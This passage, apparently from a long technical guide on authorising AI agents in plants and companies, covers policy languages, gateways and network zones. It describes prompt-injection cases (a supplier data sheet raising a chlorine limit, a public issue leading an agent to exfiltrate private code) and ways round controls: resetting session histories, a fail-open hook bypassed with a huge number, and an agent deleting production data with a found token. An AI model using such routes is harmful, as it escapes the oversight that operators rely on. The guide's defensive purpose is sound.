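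Some researchers use similar terms for the unrelated problem of allocating computing power. In *Focus Is All You Need* (2026), "Resource-aware Attention" gives the most important agents stronger models and larger budgets of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Agent Contracts* (2026) uses "resource-bounded" for AI systems with limits of this kind. An agent can stay well within a token budget and still delete a database, because deleting it takes only one short call.

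### What a job role leaves out

Many companies use role-based access control, which gives each job title a list of permitted actions. Axiomatics' *Runtime policy-driven authorization for AI Agents in automotive manufacturing* describes an invented company with car-body plants in Detroit and Munich. If engineers may modify welding parameters, an agent working for a Detroit engineer can also change the current on a Munich welder. The role, action and tool are the same whether the welder is in Detroit or Munich, and only the resource differs.

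Axiomatics, which sells software for such decisions, uses a policy whose decisions also depend on the plant, the risk of the change and whether the company has declared an emergency. Anyone may request a low-risk change at their own plant. Only engineers and managers may request a high-risk one, and only managers may approve it. In an emergency, managers may approve changes at either plant, while engineers lose the right to approve low-risk ones. With roles alone, a company with three jobs, two plants and an emergency mode could need 12 roles (3 × 2 × 2). With twenty plants, it could need 120.

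Axiomatics presents its approval step as a separation of duties, but the published rules don't require the approver to be a different person from the requester, so an agent working for a manager could request a high-risk change and then approve it.

### Four answers and one overlap

We can write the decision as a function of five inputs:

decision = *D*(person, agent, action, resource, context)

The context is anything else relevant at that moment, such as the time or the current task. The function returns one of four answers: permit, permit within limits, ask a person, or refuse. A component called the policy decision point works out the answer, and another, called the policy enforcement point, lets the request through or stops it.

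*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI systems, uses four inputs instead: principal (whoever makes the request), action, resource and context. Listing the person and the agent as separate inputs makes it harder to overlook the person.

*Authorization and Governance for AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, uses almost the same four answers. Its version of a limited permission is "mask", which carries out the request with some of the data hidden. In its example, a user asks a finance agent to create a purchase order for 70,000. The user may call the purchasing API, but the sample policy limits an analyst to 50,000, so the order has to wait for approval. The decision point applies absolute prohibitions first, such as rules on where data may go, and considers approval last, so a manager can't approve something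 the company forbids outright.

An agent working for someone should have only the permissions that all the relevant limits have in common:

effective permission = what the person may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the present context allows

The symbol ∩ means overlap. This rule follows from the definition of a grant in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research. A grant passes part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's limits. For example, the wholesaler's temporary clerk may only view purchase orders, while the agent may view and cancel them. The overlap is viewing, so the agent can't cancel an order for the clerk.

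The same rule applies to ranges. Suppose an operator may set a chlorine dose between 1.0 and 3.0 milligrams per litre and the agent between 1.5 and 2.5. While a sensor is under repair, the company forbids anything above 2.2. The agent may then choose a value from 1.5 to 2.2 for that operator.

A resource-aware policy prevents a confused deputy only if the requester's identity reaches the decision point, which it often doesn't when several programs share one account. A scheduled job has no requester, so the company must name someone whose authority the job uses. Otherwise the agent may be able to do everything its service account can.

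### Where the facts about a resource come from

A company has to collect each resource's attributes from several places. The examples are for a chlorine setpoint, except where the table names another resource.

| Attribute | Example | Usual source | When it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Essential to the water supply | Equipment inventory and the managers who depend on it | When the plant adds a backup system or loses one |
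| Physical consequence | Too much or too little chlorine in the water | Engineers' study of the plant's hazards | When engineers alter the process |
| Reversibility | The number is easy to restore, but the water isn't | Process engineers; for data, the backup settings | When conditions or backup arrangements change |
| State | Automatic control, sensor working | Live readings from the plant | Within seconds |
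| Owner | Water quality manager | Inventory or staff records | When people change jobs |
| Data sensitivity | Low here, high for a supplier's bank account | The company's data classification | When someone adds a field or a copy |

The state is the hardest of these to keep current, and some proposals omit it. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) gives each tool or resource a fixed risk score based on its importance to the business. A language model then combines the scores for a task, for instance by taking the highest one. A fixed score can distinguish an important pump from an unimportant one, but it doesn't change when a technician opens the pump's casing.

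The agent should not supply the resource attributes used in the decision, because an agent that follows injected text could describe the production database as a test copy. In ashwinijwaghmare7's pattern, the agent works out the action, the resource and the attributes, and sends them to the decision point. A safer design has the decision point take only the resource's identifier from the request and look up the attributes itself. The enforcement point must then make sure that the action reaches the same resource.

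### Five requests from a water utility's agent

Consider a utility that doses more chlorine than Ruth's waterworks because its water travels further. Its setpoint is 1.8 milligrams per litre, and its engineers have approved a range of 1.5 to 2.5. One agent helps in both the plant and the office. A reasonable policy might give these answers:

| Request | Attributes that decide it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
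| Read a chlorine level | No physical effect, low data sensitivity | Permit, from the plant's archive |
| Move the dose setpoint from 1.8 to 2.0 | Critical, affects the water, now under automatic control | Permit within limits of 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Switch a dosing pump to manual | Critical, removes automatic correction, safe only if someone is watching | Ask the duty operator |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No physical effect, sensitive, payments hard to recover | Ask someone in finance, who phones the supplier on a known number |
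| Delete a cloud backup | Critical, may be impossible to undo, no urgent reason | Refuse; a fixed schedule removes old backups |

Switching the pump to manual can change the chlorine dose, though it may look safer than changing the dose directly because it doesn't alter any number. In manual, the pump adds chlorine at a constant rate whatever the sensor reads. If the flow of water halves, the dose doubles from 2.0 to 4.0 milligrams per litre.

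The bank details need a different approver because a duty operator cannot know whether a supplier has really changed banks. The decision point uses the owner attribute to identify the approver. Other utilities could reasonably set different rules, such as requiring approval for every setpoint change during the agent's first few months.

The setpoint rule looks like this in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS:

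```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"dosing-agent",
    action == Action::"changeSetpoint",
    resource == Setpoint::"chlorine-dose"
)
when {
    context.requestedBy in Group::"duty-operators" &&
    resource.mode == "automatic" &&
    context.secondsSinceReading <= 60 &&
    context.newValue.greaterThanOrEqual(resource.lowestDose) &&
    context.newValue.lessThanOrEqual(resource.highestDose)
};
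```

The first part names the agent, action and resource. The conditions require that a duty operator made the request, the controller is in automatic mode, the latest chlorine reading is no more than a minute old, and the new dose is within the resource's approved range. A request for 2.0 passes, but one for 8 fails. Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, so the setpoint stays at 1.8. A `forbid` rule would override this permission, so the utility could add one to block all changes during maintenance.

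Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the utility has to build the other two answers around it. The range in the rule sets the limits. For the pump, one rule could let the agent request a switch to manual, and another could let only the duty operator approve that request.

Products that use Cedar don't always support rules like this one. In March 2026, AWS made generally available its Cedar-based controls for agents, which run in a gateway between agents and their tools (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). But AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that the "resource" in these policies must be the gateway, and that the only context available is the tool's input. A policy can check that the requested dose is at most 2.5, because that number is part of the call, but it can't look up whether the pump is in automatic mode. The utility could write the range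 into the rule and have the tool check the plant's state.

Even a short rule can differ from what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds may be "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This error only inconveniences a customer, but the opposite error could allow a dangerous value. The utility should therefore test its dose rule at 1.5 and 2.5, and just outside that range.

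### Four families of research

Zhou and Zhang sort recent work on agent access control into four families. Each relies on something a company has to get right separately.

| Family | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Policy specification and derivation | Turns tasks, company rules and preferences into checks | Rules that match what people meant |
| Identity and delegation | Shows who acts for whom, and limits the authority passed on | Verified identities, and permissions that the company can withdraw |
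| Action and resource enforcement | Checks tool calls and access to resources | Complete coverage, and correct knowledge of what each call does |
| Information-flow control | Limits where data may go after an agent reads it | Accurate labels that stay with the data |

A resource-aware policy draws on the first three. It can deny an agent access to the supplier table, but once the agent has read a bank account number, only information-flow control tracks that number into an email or a summary.

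*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) is an example of the third family. Each permission pairs an action with a resource, and the resources form a tree. In a calendar, October contains 15 October, so permission to read the month also covers the day. When an agent makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call needs. The system subtracts those the agent already has and allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, it refuses a call to change events on the 15th and 16th if the agent has permission only for the 15th.

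A resource-aware policy relies on the application describing each call correctly. In the paint factory, the business system would probably describe a new product code as a change to an order and omit the mixer that will read it the next morning. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list the resources a tool may touch, where it may send data and what it may change elsewhere. An effect contract for the order tool could include the mixer's recipe, but someone would have to update the contract whenever the tool changed.

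A correct policy can also lose its meaning on the way to the system that enforces it. In the survey's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the credential issued to the agent only permits it to "send mail". The mail service correctly accepts the credential and would also deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as

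α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and ℰ gives the effects these allow. The mapping α restates those effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The condition is that the system allows nothing the policy doesn't permit. Sending the summary to Bob breaks this condition even though every component performed its check correctly. A waterworks would have the same problem if it turned the range 1.5 to 2.5 into a general permission to write to the PLC.

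### Elastic least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs, which depends on how the agent chooses to do the task. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for writing a report: one processes the approved records locally, while the other sends a larger set to an outside service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the agent could write the report with less access.

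Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, want agents to take this into account as they plan. In a test they cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. Asking people to approve each extra permission is a weak remedy, since one company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests.

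Under this proposal, the agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more within limits set by its owner, but some combinations of permissions are always forbidden. Each borrowed permission is a lease that expires, and holding it uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses and can return one early to conserve the rest. A trusted component outside the agent issues the credentials and enforces the limits.

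The cost per minute is

cost = *s* × sum of (*h* × *w*)

The power *w* of each borrowed permission could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how many of three properties the session has: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for sending data out or changing something. It is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two, and under the ceiling the system refuses any request that would add the third. A property stays with the session even after the agent returns the permission that introduced it, because the agent may retain what it read.

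Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to repair a failed build. It first borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, or 9 units. It then adds write access, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute for another six minutes, or 84 units. The total cost is 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units and kept write access open more than three times as long.

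In a second example, text hidden in a public issue tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories, one a minute, while the price climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and it can't afford a ninth. The user receives one request covering 22 repositories, which looks odd for an agent that is supposed to be summarising issues. The ceiling blocks both attempts to publish, the second after the agent has lost access to the private code. But the agent has still had read access to each of the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes.

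These figures come from a short simulation with numbers chosen to show how the model behaves, and Parkinson and colleagues say the figures are not an empirical result. The simulated agent in the first example saves units because the researchers gave it a sensible plan. Whether real agents would respond to the prices is an open question.

The budget limits how much borrowed authority an agent can hold over time, however the agent behaves. An agent that starts with a full budget of 600 units and gets a refill of 5 units a minute can spend at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour. That is enough to hold at most five write permissions for the whole hour, and fewer once the multipliers apply. An owner can raise the limit by approving extra credit.

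For a waterworks, this guarantee is less useful than the ceiling. An agent uses up its budget by holding a permission over time, but writing a setpoint of 8 takes a fraction of a second and would use almost none of it. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and recommend that, for any authority whose misuse can't be undone, the policy should either forbid it through the ceiling or require approval for each use. Sudden loss of access could also be dangerous in a plant. If the budget ran out while an agent had a valve open, someone else would have to close it.

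### Missing resources and old labels

A policy can protect only the resources and routes that the company knows about. Like Zhu and Wang's broker, the design by Parkinson and colleagues depends above all on complete coverage, but tools may keep credentials that the issuing component never recorded. Parkinson and colleagues also assume that the labels are correct. If someone labels a tool as having no outside connection when it has one, the ceiling may allow the combination it is supposed to forbid.

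When an inventory is incomplete, the usual answer is to refuse access to anything without a label, but whether a policy does so depends on how its rules are written. According to Cedar's documentation, a condition that uses a missing attribute doesn't match. The chlorine rule therefore grants no permission for a setpoint without a recorded upper limit, which is safe. But if the utility permits deletion in general and forbids it when a resource's criticality is "high", the agent can delete a new backup without a label, because the backup doesn't match the `forbid` rule. The rule should instead forbid deletion unless the resource has a criticality label and the label is "low".

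If a policy refuses every unlabelled resource, staff who can't get their work done may label hundreds of items in an afternoon without checking them, or give the agent a way around the policy. A company could begin by letting agents change only a short list of well-understood resources, and add others as engineers check them.

Labels also go out of date. Cedar's documentation warns against reusing identifiers, because whoever receives an old identifier also receives its permissions. Similarly, if the utility replaces dosing pump P-101 with one twice as powerful and keeps the name, a speed limit that suited the old pump now allows twice the dose.

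Fast-changing facts need a time limit, such as the 60 seconds in the chlorine rule, and slow-changing ones need a review date. If a label has expired, the decision point can refer the request to a person instead of relying on the old value. Even a fresh fact can change between the decision and the action, as when an operator switches a pump to manual just after the check. Zhou and Zhang therefore say that systems must reassess authorisation while work continues. For a plant, this means rechecking the state as close to the controller as possible.

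### Requests that are allowed but make no sense

Suppose the chlorine sensor is dirty and reads too low, so the agent raises the dose from 1.8 to 2.4. The rule allows this change because an operator asked for the water to be kept on target, the reading is recent and the new dose is in range, but the change is still a mistake. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that their own system, which can keep an agent within its permissions, can't ensure that the agent takes the correct action.

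*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed rules can't fully judge whether a request is appropriate. It proposes combining them with a separate component that considers the user's intention, the current task and the agent's recent actions. A classifier sends clear cases to the fixed rules and ambiguous ones to this component, which can allow, change or refuse a request or pass it to a person. The component runs outside the agent, so an attacker who manipulates the agent doesn't directly control the component. But the paper acknowledges that an attacker could alter the context the agent supplies and so get approval for something harmful.

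*Pincer* (2026), a system for controlling coding agents, handles a similar problem by combining votes. Its main decision component never receives a file's contents, so hidden instructions in the file can't influence it, but it also can't apply a rule such as "allow access only if the file contains no secrets". Pincer therefore adds a vote from a component that reads the file, and allows access only if every vote is in favor. Text in the file might cause that component to approve access, but the other votes could still block it.

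The same arrangement would suit a waterworks. Fixed rules would check every setpoint change, and a model could then review the agent's reasons and object or call an operator. If an attacker fooled the model, the rules would still require a dose between 1.5 and 2.5. This is safer than letting the model approve exceptions, although the model's false alarms would delay some sensible changes. The model might also miss the dirty sensor unless it had a second measurement for comparison.

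### Steps that are safe only on their own

An agent can also do harm through a series of requests that are each permitted. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document and then sends a message outside the company.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains why better labels on each resource wouldn't solve this. In its example, an agent may change a piece of software or change which version receives customer traffic, but must not send customers to unreviewed code. Either change is acceptable alone, but once the agent has changed the software, the decision point must refuse the traffic change until someone has reviewed the code. The traffic request is identical in the safe and unsafe cases, so a rule that ignores earlier events has to give the same answer in both.

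A policy can take an agent's earlier actions into account if they are included in the context. AWS's Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, can do this. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows rules that require an earlier approval, limit a running total or impose a waiting period between actions. At the utility, the chlorine rule would let an agent swing the dose between 1.5 and 2.5 every minute. A one-hour waiting period after each change would prevent this.

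Rules based on an agent's past actions are easy to get wrong when the agent makes several requests at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 limit on transfers that sends three requests for $2,000 each before any of them finishes. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero each time, so it allows all three, for $6,000. Changing one word in the rule so that it adds up requests instead makes it refuse the third.

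Several agents can exceed a limit in the same way. If a company authorises the purchase of one pump and the agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one, they may buy two. Zhou and Zhang recommend first reserving a share of the common limit, as Zhu and Wang's broker does, and making the check and the reservation one indivisible step. If a request times out, its share must stay reserved until someone finds out whether the purchase went through.

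The history must also be complete. In AWS's service, it covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that starting a new session begins a new count, so a caller can avoid these limits by starting one. Conditions also can't look back more than 24 hours. It would be better for the connector to keep one history of all changes to the chlorine setpoint, including those made by operators and other agents. An agent that started a new session would then still have to wait out the hour.

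Software can analyse an ordinary set of Cedar rules in advance, but according to InfoQ, it cannot do this for a set that includes conditions on past events. The utility could keep its fixed dose limits in a separate set of ordinary rules and require both sets to allow each change. It could then still prove that no combination of permissions lets the agent set a dose above 2.5, as long as the recorded limit is correct. To prove that a series of permitted doses is safe for the water, the utility would need a model of the treatment process, which neither set of rules contains.

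## Enforcing policy in front of systems that cannot check it themselves

A rule that limits the chlorine dose to 2.5 milligrams per litre has no effect unless some component stops a request for 8. An old PLC can't do this, because it accepts any valid message that reaches it. The AI model can't do it reliably either, because text it reads may change what it does. The check therefore has to run in separate software or hardware that every request passes through before it reaches the PLC.

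### Rules that only the model enforces

Many companies begin by writing their rules into the agent's instructions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent products as of April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons. The products had 14 policy layers, or separate mechanisms for applying rules, and 5 of these relied on the model to obey written instructions. One example is CLAUDE.md, a file of plain-language instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. The exact count is a little uncertain because the paper names the coding agent Devin as an example but leaves it out of its list of the 14 layers.

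Suppose the waterworks tells its agent never to set the chlorine above 2.5, and hidden text in a supplier's data sheet gives an emergency limit of 8. If the model follows the data sheet, the rule has failed in the situation it was meant for. Wang and colleagues call relying on such a rule no better than "asking the agent to promise to behave". Written instructions are still worth having because they probably prevent some accidental mistakes, but they can't enforce the limit.

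Having a second model review the first one's actions helps, but an attacker may be able to manipulate it with text too. Wang and colleagues rate an ordinary program that checks each request against fixed rules, and restrictions in the operating system, as more reliable. They also found that end users mostly write rules in plain language, which is the most weakly enforced, while the strongest methods need a programmer or administrator. At a waterworks, the chemist who knows the safe dose may therefore write it as a plain-language rule that is weakly enforced.

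*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that runs on a local computer, in which the model proposes an action and the program around it decides whether to carry it out. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety, and the tools themselves still have to be secure.

### A gateway that holds the credentials

A gateway is software that checks an agent's requests and forwards only the permitted ones. It works best if the agent has no password or key for the system behind the gateway, because the agent then can't connect to that system directly.

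InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes such a gateway for cloud servers. The agent sends it a request to apply a plan, a file describing the servers to create or change. The gateway checks the request's format and consults a separate policy engine, which acts as the policy decision point. If the engine approves the request, the gateway queues the job. A short-lived program called a runner carries out the job in a temporary workspace, then deletes the workspace.

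The sample policy has four rules. It lets one agent work on every system but bars another from production. It requires the plan's fingerprint, a number calculated from the file's contents, to match that of a registered plan. It rejects any plan whose filename ends in "-destroy.plan", and it permits changes only during working hours on weekdays.

All but the first of these rules have gaps. A plan named "cleanup.plan" could delete the same servers if someone had registered it. InfoQ acknowledges that the sample does not tie the fingerprint to the file the runner executes, so the executed plan could differ from the approved one. The article gives the permitted hours as 9:00 to 17:00 UTC, but the code uses New York time, which is four or five hours behind. The gateway also checks the time only when a request arrives, so a job that waits in the queue could run after hours. InfoQ presents the code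 as a reference design, not a hardened product. These gaps are easy to fix, but a company's own first version will probably have similar ones.

Even a flawless version of these rules would allow some bad decisions. In InfoQ's example, a company keeps standby servers in case its main region fails. An agent looking for savings sees that they have no traffic and deletes them. The sample policy would allow the deletion if the agent had access to production and somebody had registered the plan.

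An agent can bypass the gateway if another credential still works. The agent at PocketOS deleted production data with a token it had found, and a gateway would not have stopped it. At the wholesaler, an agent that can read the web shop's settings could find the shared password and log in to the database directly. People may also bypass a slow gateway, so InfoQ aims for a decision in under 100 milliseconds. To prevent direct connections, the company has to replace the old passwords when it installs the gateway.

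### Data that flows only outwards

If an agent needs only readings, the plant can remove the agent's route into the plant network. Guidance on AI in OT from CISA and its partners encourages designs in which the plant pushes data out for AI systems to use, so that they have no persistent access to that network. At the waterworks, a program inside the plant could copy the chlorine readings to an office database every minute. The agent would query that database and have no connection to the PLC.

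A firewall can block connections that start outside the plant, but the connections it allows also carry replies, and a malicious reply might do damage by exploiting a flaw in the sending program. A data diode is hardware that carries data in one direction only, so a stolen password or wrong setting cannot let a command back through it. However, the sender gets no confirmation, so people in the plant may not notice if the office database stops recording.

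Information can still get into the plant by other routes. Ruth may read the agent's bad advice and type in the wrong setpoint herself. The paint factory's production orders would still reach the mixer over their own connection. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* also warns that removable media, such as USB sticks, give attackers a significant route into isolated systems.

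*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a prototype that lets an agent read the state of medical devices and propose changes. The gateway checks each proposal against a policy and logs it, but never carries it out, even after approval. Before allowing an agent to make any changes, a plant could run the same arrangement for several months and compare the agent's proposals with what the operators did.

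### Network zones and a check on each command

A zone is a group of devices with similar security needs, separated from the rest of the network by a firewall or other barrier. The barrier allows only approved connections, so a compromised office laptop can't connect directly to a PLC. CISA recommends designing each zone to keep working when outside networks fail, and separating safety systems from ordinary controllers. It also warns that people connect networks meant to stay separate, misconfigure the barriers and write overly broad rules.

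A barrier that checks only identity can't control what someone does after connecting. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (Medam and Quinelato, 2026) works through this problem for a car plant where outside suppliers connect to PLCs that accept Modbus commands from anyone. With an identity check alone, a supplier who connected to monitor a machine could also change its settings, so the paper adds a second check. The first check reads the supplier's certificate and assigns the connection to a zone. The second is a proxy, a program in front of the PLC that reads the function code in each Modbus message to tell whether it reads registers (codes 3 and 4, for example) or writes them (6 and 16). The proxy passes reads and refuses writes, along with any message it can't interpret.

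Two of their other rules would be useful for agents, and Medam and Quinelato found neither in the standards they checked. Under the first, if a valid certificate names a role the policy doesn't recognise, the network isolates the connection and raises an alert. A plant that issues its first certificate with the role "AI agent" could easily trigger this rule. The second rule requires a record of which version of the risk assessment each policy came from, and stops the policy from taking effect if the assessment has since changed. If the waterworks revised its assessment after installing an agent, it couldn't put a policy based on the old one into force.

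Medam and Quinelato derived 23 rules from 37 possible threats. By their analysis, the rules covered 11 of the 13 security goals in scope, but they did not test the rules on a network.

The proxy protects the PLC only from traffic that passes through the proxy. The PLC still accepts commands from anything on its own side of the proxy, so an AI tool on an engineer's laptop there can bypass it. If the plant lets the agent write to the chlorine register, the proxy will also pass a value of 8 unless it checks the value as well as the function code.

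### Playbooks that carry out what an agent proposes

A plant can also let an agent start changes without letting it write values. Suppose the waterworks has a playbook called "return chlorine to normal". It checks that the sensor is working, writes 0.8 to the controller, waits ten minutes and reads the sensor again. The agent can request this playbook, but it can't drop a decimal point, because the playbook doesn't take a number from it, and it can't invent a new sequence of commands.

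The agent can still choose the wrong playbook, or the right one at the wrong time. Many playbooks also need an input, such as which pump to restart, and the agent may name the wrong pump. Staff can undo the protection by adding a playbook that writes any value to any register, which is tempting when an unusual job comes up. Restricting the agent to playbooks also means it can't fix a problem for which nobody has written one.

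### Microsoft's deployment on its cloud network

In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Malik, Jayasinghe and four colleagues at Microsoft report on eight months of using this arrangement. Their system controls more than 20 agents that help run network equipment across hundreds of data centres, as well as more than 60 playbooks and more than 30 tools.

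Each agent request carries a combined identity made up of a token from the person the agent is working for, the agent's own identity, and the circumstances, such as the incident that prompted the work. The agent gets only the access that all three allow. This links every action to a named person, but that person must have an active session. An agent responding to a fault overnight may be unable to act because nobody is logged in to authorize it.

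The request then passes through five layers of permission, and any of them can refuse it.

| Layer | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Basic access to the whole system | The caller must belong to a security group |
| Tool | Which services the agent may use | The network map, but not the device proxy |
| Function | Which operations it may perform | Reading a device's details, but not updating its settings |
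| Parameter | Which values it may supply | No environment whose name matches a "prod" pattern |
| Context | The present circumstances | Only during an active incident, and on at most 10 devices |

The parameter layer refused more requests than any other layer. Its rules match patterns of text, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that patterns can't express every restriction. One sample rule blocks environments whose names start with "prod-", so it would miss a live system named "production-east".

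What an agent may do also depends on the kind of system it wants to reach.

| System | AI agent | Workflow engine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
| Office and development tools | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
| Core platform | Read only | Read and write | Read; write with temporary extra rights |
| Network devices through a proxy | Read only | Read and write | Read and write with temporary extra rights |
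| Network devices directly | No access | No access | Emergencies only |

More detailed rules govern all of this access. When an agent finds a fault that requires changing a core system, it hands the repair to a playbook that engineers have already reviewed and tested.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised writes in eight months | 0 |
| Detected attempts to gain extra privileges | 47, all blocked |
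| Average delay for a permission check | 3.2 milliseconds |
| Delay within which 99% of checks finished | 8.1 milliseconds |
| Legitimate operations wrongly refused | 0.3% |
| Playbook runs | 1,474 |

The count of zero unauthorised writes is good evidence that the enforcement worked, but little evidence of how agents would behave with write access to core systems, because the design never gave them any. The count also excludes authorised mistakes. If an agent picked the wrong device and a playbook restarted it, the write would still be authorised. Malik and colleagues don't report how often agents chose the wrong playbook or device.

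The 47 blocked attempts are harder to interpret, because the count excludes undetected attempts and some of those counted may have been errors rather than attacks. Malik and colleagues report that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permissions because the models hallucinated capabilities. This is a strong argument for refusing by default.

The paper also gives differing figures for the system's workload. The abstract gives thousands of operations a day, while a results table gives 450 agent operations a day across all agents. Playbook runs alone can't explain the gap, because 1,474 runs over eight months is about six a day. The larger figure may count each playbook step separately, but the paper gives no explanation. If the 0.3% applies to the 450, the system refused one or two legitimate requests a day.

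Malik and colleagues evaluated a system they had designed themselves, and report no outside test and no comparison with a simpler design. An independent attempt to get an agent past the five layers would provide much better evidence than a count of incidents in normal use.

The way the rules were written may be just as useful to other companies. From the fourth month, the team that owned each tool wrote its rules in files that other staff reviewed. The median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. Quick changes matter because staff who wait a week for a permission may look for a way around the system. The arrangement depends on each team knowing enough about security to write good rules.

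A waterworks could copy the layers and the playbooks, but its network would also have to block every route to the PLC that bypasses them.

### Devices that cannot authenticate or wait

CISA's April 2026 guide on zero trust (checking every request, wherever it comes from) covers operational technology (OT) in general rather than AI agents. CISA considers applying office methods wholesale to OT "neither reasonable nor feasible", and much of the guide explains what to do when equipment can't make these checks itself.

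If a device can't check credentials, CISA advises putting the checks in front of it. Its strongest recommendation for remote access is a jump host, a well-protected computer that is the only way into the plant network. People log in to it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and it can record what they do. The PLC behind it remains unchanged. For an agent, the plant would need a substitute for the phone code, such as a person who opens the session.

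If a plant can't switch to a secure version of its protocol, CISA suggests sending the old one through a protected tunnel. A gateway at each end authenticates and encrypts the traffic, and the PLC still receives ordinary Modbus. This protects messages between the two gateways, but not on the cable from the last gateway to the PLC.

Where equipment can't tolerate delay, CISA prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them. A signature shows who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, but leaves the message readable. Encrypting everything takes more work, and an expired certificate could stop the plant from communicating. With signatures alone, equipment can still read messages after the certificate expires. Operators have to decide beforehand whether the equipment should act on those messages, since attackers could exploit equipment that accepts unverified ones. CISA adds that constantly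 changing readings are often not worth encrypting on hardware with limited computing power.

CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable". A plant should have documented procedures and possibly a break-glass account, which lets an operator bypass the normal checks in an emergency, expires soon afterwards and leaves a detailed record. Ruth may need one if a pump is flooding the building and the login server is down. There is no good reason to give the agent one, because it would bypass the checks that limit the agent. Ordinary temporary permissions also have to be granted on time, or staff will set up unofficial ways to get access.

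Microsoft's combined identity is difficult to copy in a plant because CISA tells plants not to connect their office and OT identity systems directly. If the systems were connected, an attacker who stole an office login could use it in the plant. Ruth probably talks to the agent under her office login, so a gateway between the two networks would have to match that login to a separate plant account. Anyone who could edit the list of matches could give themselves her authority over the pumps.

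### When the gateway fails

A gateway that can't reach a decision on a request either refuses it (fail-closed) or lets it through (fail-open). For an agent's commands to a plant, refusing is nearly always better, because the PLC keeps dosing to its last setpoint and the agent's request can usually wait.

Refusal is safe only if the operators don't depend on the same gateway. If Ruth's screen also sends its commands through the gateway, a crash cuts off both her and the agent, so her route should be separate. CISA and its partners advise that any process using AI should be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control.

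If the gateway stops after an agent has opened a valve but before the agent has closed it, refusing all further commands leaves the valve open. A playbook that runs inside the plant can avoid this because it can finish the sequence without the gateway. When the gateway restarts, it should discard any queued requests or check them again, because conditions in the plant may have changed.

The setting for failures can also matter when nothing appears to have failed. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system that applies one policy in four places: inside the agent's own program, in an MCP gateway, in a web proxy, and in a hook, which is a check that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Each place gave the same decision as the agent's own program on every test request it could handle, with one exception. The hook could not process whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about nine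 quadrillion) or more, and it never consulted the policy on requests that contained them.

In Shaw's example, the policy limited a search to 100 results, and an agent asked for 10³⁰. Three of the four places that checked the policy refused the request and recorded the decision. The fourth, the hook, refused it in fail-closed mode but recorded no decision. In fail-open mode, the hook only added one to a counter of missing records, and whether the request ran depended on the coding agent's own permission settings. Fail-open was the default, even for roles whose policy was supposed to be enforced, so an agent could have avoided the policy on any call by adding one enormous number.

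A rule can also have no effect because the gateway does not supply the information the rule needs. In Shaw's system, an MCP gateway with no destination settings does not pass the request's destination to the policy. A rule that allows only approved destinations then counts as "not applicable", and the request goes through. A plant should test that each rule can refuse a request everywhere the plant relies on it.

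Shaw built the system alone and tested it with artificial requests on one laptop, so the results don't show how common such faults are elsewhere, and the delays are only a rough guide. The median decision took 39.5 milliseconds in the agent's own program and 91.8 in the MCP gateway, many times longer than Microsoft's 3.2. An agent changing a setpoint can easily wait a tenth of a second, but a gateway like this is too slow to check protection messages that must arrive within 3 milliseconds.

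### One gateway in front of many devices

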